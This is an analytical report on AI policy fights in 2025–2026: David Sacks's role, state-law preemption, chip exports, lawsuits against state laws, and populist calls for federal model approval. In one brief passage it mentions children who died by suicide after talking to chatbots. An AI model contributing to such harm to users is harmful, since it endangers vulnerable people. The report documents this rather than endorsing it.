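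Dozens of technology executives defended Sacks on X. Fortune (2025) reported that they included Sam Altman and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who said he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary". SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* described Sacks spending the day resharing complaints about the Times. The executives' praise was unlikely to persuade War Room's audience because they stood to gain from his policies.

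The most concrete example in the investigation concerned crypto, not AI. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to keep a constant price, usually one dollar). Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers. That stake would be worth over $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. After the law passed, BitGo advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Hoffman replied that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo", which may be true, but a law can help a company a great deal without naming it.

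The reporters also wrote that Sacks had planned for *All-In* to host the administration's AI summit in July, with sponsors paying $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host. According to Hoffman, the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the event.

Bannon told the Times that Sacks was a prime example of an administration in which "the tech bros are out of control". He blamed an "ascendant technocratic oligarchy" for putting Trump's team on "the road to perdition". A couple of weeks later, he told NPR that Sacks's "judgment" was a "bigger problem" for him than the conflicts of interest. He feared that Sacks and his friends would seek a government bailout if AI investments collapsed. Sacks had called for a rescue of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but in November 2025 he wrote, "There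 will be no federal bailout for AI."

The record supports part of the capture charge. Sacks had large interests in the industries he advised on, and the White House gave him permission to keep them. Nobody has shown that he broke the law or backed a policy because it would pay him. A venture capitalist who believes in light regulation will tend to invest in companies that benefit from it, so Sacks's financial interests matched his opinions. This overlap makes corruption hard to prove, and it is also the usual reason for asking officials to sell their investments.

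In October, Sacks himself accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for the "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

### Jobs, "doomers" and the label "accelerationist"

The populists' main fear was job losses. Bannon said the "technocratic elite" was building a future that threatened the jobs of Trump's own supporters, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and he worried particularly about people in their twenties looking for a first job. Allen's objection was more fundamental, because he thought the companies meant to build a replacement for human beings. Bannon wanted AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until somebody understood the risks.

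Sacks thought most of this was wrong. "We've got to let the private sector cook," he said at the Amazon event in June 2025. CIO Dive reported that he also predicted there that AI would add four to five percent to economic growth. Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to…* quoted him as saying that he did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment" because it was "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of one. In December he conceded that AI might displace workers later but said it had not done so yet.

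Sacks set out his reasons in a post in August, which *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* summarised (Lichtenberg, 2025). He wrote that "doomers", his word for people who expect AI to end in disaster, had predicted that one model would start improving itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another. He said models still needed people to give them context, prompt them and check the results, and were "still at zero" at setting their own goals. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

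That described the models of August 2025. It gave little reason to think that later models, the ones Bannon was worried about, would need as much help. The evidence on jobs was also less clear than Sacks made it sound. Lichtenberg cited a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which layoffs rose 140 percent that July, with nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". But companies may blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

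In November Sacks said Americans disagreed with him because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by a few billionaires who had put more than $1 billion into work on the dangers of AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The donations are real, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, replied in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donations had shaped American opinion, one would expect the public to share the donors' fears.

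"Accelerationist" describes Sacks's policies fairly well but his beliefs less well. He wanted few rules and fast growth, and he saw AI as a race with China that America could lose through pessimism, an argument he repeated in January 2026 (Bove, 2026). But he did not look forward to machines that replace people, and he doubted that anyone was close to building them. Bannon and Allen took the AI companies' boldest predictions more seriously than he did. Sacks also worried about an "Orwellian" future in which one model or faction controlled everything.

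### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Selling chips to China seemed to contradict the idea that America was in a race with it. Sacks answered that export bans gave Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei could use the profits to compete in the rest of the world. "I wouldn't give them the latest and greatest," he said in The Daily Wire, but he would consider selling "a less current chip" to take customers away from Huawei.

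The Times reported that Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put this case to Trump in the Oval Office in July 2025, and that Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended. The chip was the H20, which Sacks called "deprecated" in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). In May he had also negotiated a deal to send 500,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared China would get access to them. Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the deal.

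On 8 December, the day of the "One Rulebook" post, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Sacks supported the decision even as he warned that state laws would let China "race ahead". Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist, concluded that the White House used China as a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell to it (Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*). On 12 December, Sacks seemed unsure that the plan to sell the chips would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

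Sacks's opponents on chip exports included Republicans who cared more about China than about state law. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wanted to limit the exports through the GAIN AI Act, and Sacks urged Senate Republicans to keep it out of the defense bill, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Sacks hoped to attach preemption to the same defense bill. He later opposed a proposal by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to let Congress block chip sales. Right-wing influencers attacked Mast's bill in a burst of similar posts, and Mast accused them of taking money to do so. Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump* found no evidence that Nvidia was involved.

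Sacks's argument about Huawei is coherent, and reasonable people hold it, but it is hard to reconcile with his case for preemption. If the AI race is so close that a disclosure law in Colorado could make the United States lose it, then selling China better chips is a strange risk.

### Did Trump's voters agree with Bannon?

Bannon warned Trump that the "broligarchs", his name for the technology billionaires, "are detested not simply by MAGA but America as a whole". Polls in 2025 do show that preemption was unpopular, at least when pollsters described it as blocking the states. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) and the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* both found this, though the two groups were campaigning against preemption. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology industry group,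 found the opposite.

| Sponsor and date | What the pollster asked | All voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May | Whether the budget bill should stop states from regulating AI for ten years | 59% against | Republicans: 50% against, 31% for |
| Institute for Family Studies, June | Support for "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% against, 18% for | Trump voters: against by more than 20 points |
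| Institute for Family Studies, November | Support for adding a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI | 57% against, 19% for | Trump voters: 43% against, 25% for, 32% unsure |
| TechNet, November | A choice between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% for one policy, 29% for 50 | Not published |

The Institute for Family Studies asked about taking power from the states without mentioning any federal rules that might replace state ones. TechNet offered a national policy as the alternative and gave people no way to answer "don't know". It then read out a series of statements, nearly all in favour of a national standard, and asked again. Support rose to 75 percent, a small increase given how leading the statements were.

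Each wording suits one side's account of the dispute. The institute's question described something like the moratorium, and TechNet's described something like the single framework Sacks said he wanted. Many voters would probably have accepted both regulators, since 73 percent in the Common Sense Media poll wanted the states and the federal government to regulate AI. A Fox News poll in December found little agreement about who should be in charge, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress. But eight in ten preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

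Trump's voters, then, leaned towards Bannon, though a third of them had no opinion on preemption in November. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published the following May, only 13 percent of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

"Betrayal" is too strong a word, given these numbers. The tech right also helped elect Trump, and Sacks's fundraiser alone raised $12 million. Some of those who spoke of betrayal also had a narrow idea of who the voters were. When Joe Allen warned Trump not to sign the order, he said people had trusted the president to defend "legacy Americans" against "not only immigrants, but the tech companies" (Nguyen, The Verge, 5 December). On the far right, "legacy Americans" means people whose families have been in the country for generations, and it usually implies white people. Allen was still linking tech to immigration in September 2026, when he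 called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants" at a debate covered in Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

This argument extended the quarrel over skilled visas, treating machines as well as foreign workers as competitors. The governors and child-safety groups, who were also part of the opposition, made their case without it.

### What the critics wanted instead

Sacks's opponents agreed on little besides stopping preemption. Bannon wanted a halt to work on superintelligence, and in May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in asking for government vetting of AI models before release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Such vetting would require a strong federal regulator, which states' rights conservatives have opposed for decades. Blackburn wanted one national standard, while DeSantis wanted Florida to write its own.

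They also disagreed about China. Banks and Mast wanted to keep chips from China so that America would stay ahead in AI, which assumes that American companies keep building it quickly. Allen wanted those companies to slow down. The two aims are compatible, since a country that slows its own companies has even more reason to hold back its rivals, but Allen objected to the technology whichever country built it.

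Davis was open to a bargain that protected his four Cs of children, conservatives, communities and creators. "If they want federal preemption, they have to deal with those issues," he said. A bill that met his terms would also take away the state laws that Allen was counting on to slow the companies down.

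## What happened to preemption, to Sacks and to the populist campaign in 2026?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding the states on AI, and the Justice Department had not won a ruling against any state AI law. Sacks had given up his post in March but still had influence with the president. Bannon had gone beyond defending state laws and wanted the most powerful AI models to need federal approval before release.

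### The lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the litigation task force on 9 January, within the 30 days the December order allowed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* (2026). The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on 24 April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law was Colorado's, the only one Trump had singled out in the order.

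Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over its AI law two weeks earlier. The law required companies to disclose information about AI used for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring, and to prevent it from discriminating. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its view, Colorado was making companies correct for unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. Sacks posted that AI models shouldn't have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

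This was an equal protection claim, not the interstate commerce argument that Andreessen Horowitz had promoted. Such a claim works only against laws about discrimination, so even a clear win in Colorado would have done little to threaten, say, California's AI safety law.

On 14 May, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's law that mostly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration had gotten much of what it wanted, much as Bullock had predicted when he said the threat would matter more than the lawsuits. But Colorado had amended the law before,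 so the federal case may only have sped up a retreat that had already started.

The Federal Trade Commission also targeted Colorado's law. On 1 July it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law. EPIC told the commission that the agency had no power to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

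The administration also took on a more awkward target, Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked one. The ban carried penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it violated free speech. In August the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

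On 4 September, the judge refused to block the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page from a site that tracks such cases, the main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed. The ruling left the free speech question largely open, but it let Minnesota enforce its law in the meantime.

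Pfefferkorn had expected officials to spare child-safety laws, while Mock doubted they would. Minnesota's ban is not purely a child-safety law, because it is not limited to pictures of children. But an administration that wanted to avoid the subject would probably not have chosen this case, so Mock's suspicion looks more plausible than it did in December 2025.

### The missing list and the broadband money

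The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish its list of "onerous" state laws but had not done so by May, according to Cooper and Weaver (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the law firm Baker Botts had described the list as the first step, after which Commerce would refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department would sue, and a court would decide whether to block the law. The Justice Department joined the Colorado lawsuit without a published list.

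The threat to withhold broadband money depended on the same list. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the BEAD programme, was supposed to explain in March how AI laws would affect a state's share of the money left over after building networks. On 30 June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee there was "no final decision". About $20 billion was on hold, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, reminded Roth that Congress had not made the money depend on "whether a state regulates AI". Roth said only that the agency would comply with the law.

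In September NTIA decided to spend some of the money on homes and businesses that its earlier bidding round had missed. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that more guidance on the rest would not come soon. When California accepted its broadband grant in November, it did dispute the federal conditions, but Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the argument was about net neutrality and rules requiring phone companies to serve everyone in their area.

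So no state had visibly lost money because of an AI law under the condition that looked most dangerous to the states in December. But the delay held up money for every state, including those that had passed no AI laws. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, was among those asking Roth when the delay would end.

### The bargains in Congress

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March, six days before Sacks left, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace conflicting state laws. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Blackburn's rival plan for a national standard gave children and creators more protection.

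In June the White House tried to win support from people like Blackburn. It offered to back three measures in return for three years of preemption, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The measures were Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, and a federal requirement for age checks online. Blackburn led the work on the text. Free speech groups objected to the package.

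These were better terms than Cruz had given Blackburn the previous summer, because preemption would last three years instead of five and the deal now included her bill. The package also partly met Mike Davis's conditions by covering children and creators, but it did not address his complaints about censorship of conservatives or his demands for local communities.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had said that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing", and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, in return, developers with more than $500 million in annual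 revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Those substantive federal rules answer the complaint that the 2025 proposals would have left AI companies unregulated. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. Opponents were not satisfied. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose the bill. Critics in 2025 had said that Congress was offering nothing, but Carson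 worried that Congress would write one set of rules and the technology would outgrow them.

By November Trahan had moved towards Carson's position. The leading bill was now the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. Its text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on companies that use AI, on children and on state purchasing. But on 19 November Trahan published an explanation calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal law would survive.

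Sacks would lose much of what he had wanted under a floor. Suppose the federal law required a company to report a dangerous incident within 30 days and New York required it within three. Under a ceiling, the company would have 30 days everywhere. Under a floor, it would have three days in New York and would probably use that deadline nationwide. The patchwork Sacks complained about would remain, with a federal minimum added. Courts would also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective", which is not always obvious.

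None of these bills had become law by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Democrats' midterm victory makes a ceiling much less likely, because they will control both houses from January and can choose which bills reach a vote. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, described the prospect as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". But Trump can veto a floor, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. If the two sides cannot agree, the states keep their laws, because preemption needs a new statute.

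### Why did Sacks leave?

Sacks announced his departure on 26 March, in a Bloomberg Television interview about the new framework. He said he had "used up that time", meaning the 130 days a year that his temporary status allowed. He would now co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A news report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), noted that people had already been asking why he was still in the job more than a year after his appointment.

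There is little to support suggestions that Sacks lost the post because of populist pressure or his remarks on the Iran war. The 130-day limit was a condition of the job from the start, and if anything he left later than expected. A president who wanted to be rid of him would also have had little reason to give him another advisory role. The limit explains why Sacks had to leave eventually, but not why he left that week. The framework is a simpler explanation for the timing than Bannon or Iran, because it completed the main task that the December order had given him.

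Trump does not seem to have appointed another czar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over some urgent AI business, but in September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described Sacks as a "top Trump adviser on AI". He had lost his formal consulting roles under the December order, which gave them to the czar's office and not to him personally, but he could still telephone the president.

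### The May letter and the postponed order

In May, Sacks showed how much that mattered. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so it had limited the model's release. Officials then worked for weeks on an executive order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

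In the week Trump was due to sign it, more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, published a letter asking for much more. They wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models. The signers argued that systems that could help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserved the same care as nuclear systems and aviation. The activist group Humans First organised the letter, and Bannon told Axios that it "takes us next level."

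On 21 May, Trump postponed signing the order while technology executives were already on their way to Washington for the ceremony. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to risk America's lead over China. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all called Trump that day. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

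It is hard to say how much of this was Sacks's doing, because Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build AI models and had their own reasons to call. Sacks and the others only delayed the policy. Within two weeks, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced ones), as Roll Call reported in its article on the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

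The populists got even less of what they wanted. They had asked for a system in which the government could refuse permission, but Trump had agreed only to reviews that a company could decline. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, came closest to their position when he suggested reviewing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, but Susie Wiles publicly rebuked him.

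Republican voters may be closer to Bannon than to Wiles on this. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published the day after the postponement, 79 percent of them wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such powers, and few people would favour releasing a model described as a national security threat, so the 87 percent may overstate support for letting the government block models.

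### Sacks against the calls for a slowdown

The argument changed again in September because leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. Researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic and warned about the technology. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News.

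He also argued that if the companies thought they were moving too fast, they could slow down without asking Washington for anything in return. He wanted product liability, meaning lawsuits by people harmed by a product, to keep them careful, and he opposed a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

This answers the "amnesty" charge better than most of what Sacks said in 2025, because product liability is largely state law and he had always said that preemption would spare laws that apply to everyone. It answers the May letter less well, because a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage if its model helped someone release a deadly virus.

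Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* asked Congress for compulsory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), repeating an accusation he had made against the company in October 2025. He has a point, since Anthropic can afford a testing regime more easily than a new competitor could. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and a company seeking an advantage does not usually ask the government for power to stop its own work.

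In July 2025 Bannon had named Amodei as one of four people driving "a completely unregulated AI". But Amodei's plan showed that both men now wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, which put them both at odds with Sacks.

### Bannon and Sanders at the same conference

On 15 September Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, just after Bernie Sanders. The Future of Life Institute organised the event around 33 principles, including that people must stay in charge of AI and that AI companies should be accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The other speakers included Hollywood actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

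Sanders and Bannon sounded alike on the technology industry. Sanders told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted regulation, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both also wanted to stop the development of superintelligence. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, were about to introduce a bill to ban it.

Sanders and Bannon were far apart on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

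The difference matters because China is the main argument against both of them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that weekend that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that companies should police their own safety. Sanders would try to get China to stop too, which requires Beijing's agreement and a way to check that it complies. Bannon's cutoff would need no agreement from Beijing, but it would make one harder to reach. It might slow Chinese companies, but it could not guarantee that they would stop while American ones did.

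### From state law to federal approval

In the summer of 2025, Bannon was asking the Senate to delete one provision so that states could keep their own laws. By May 2026 he was asking for a federal power to keep a company's product off the market. The larger demand was consistent with his earlier position, since he had already wanted a halt to superintelligence in 2025, and a state legislature cannot bring one about on its own.

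The populists' new demand, compulsory approval, is much harder to win than the removal of the moratorium, which required four Republican senators to join the Democrats. Compulsory approval requires a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of a president who postponed even a voluntary version after a few phone calls.

It is also hard to reconcile with the old one. Congress would naturally put preemption in a law that gives Washington control over powerful models, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the May letter and then opposed that draft because of its preemption clause, although he praised its attention to catastrophic risks. He wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". Trahan's floor would come close to that, but it would need the votes of Democrats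 whom Bannon has long tried to defeat.
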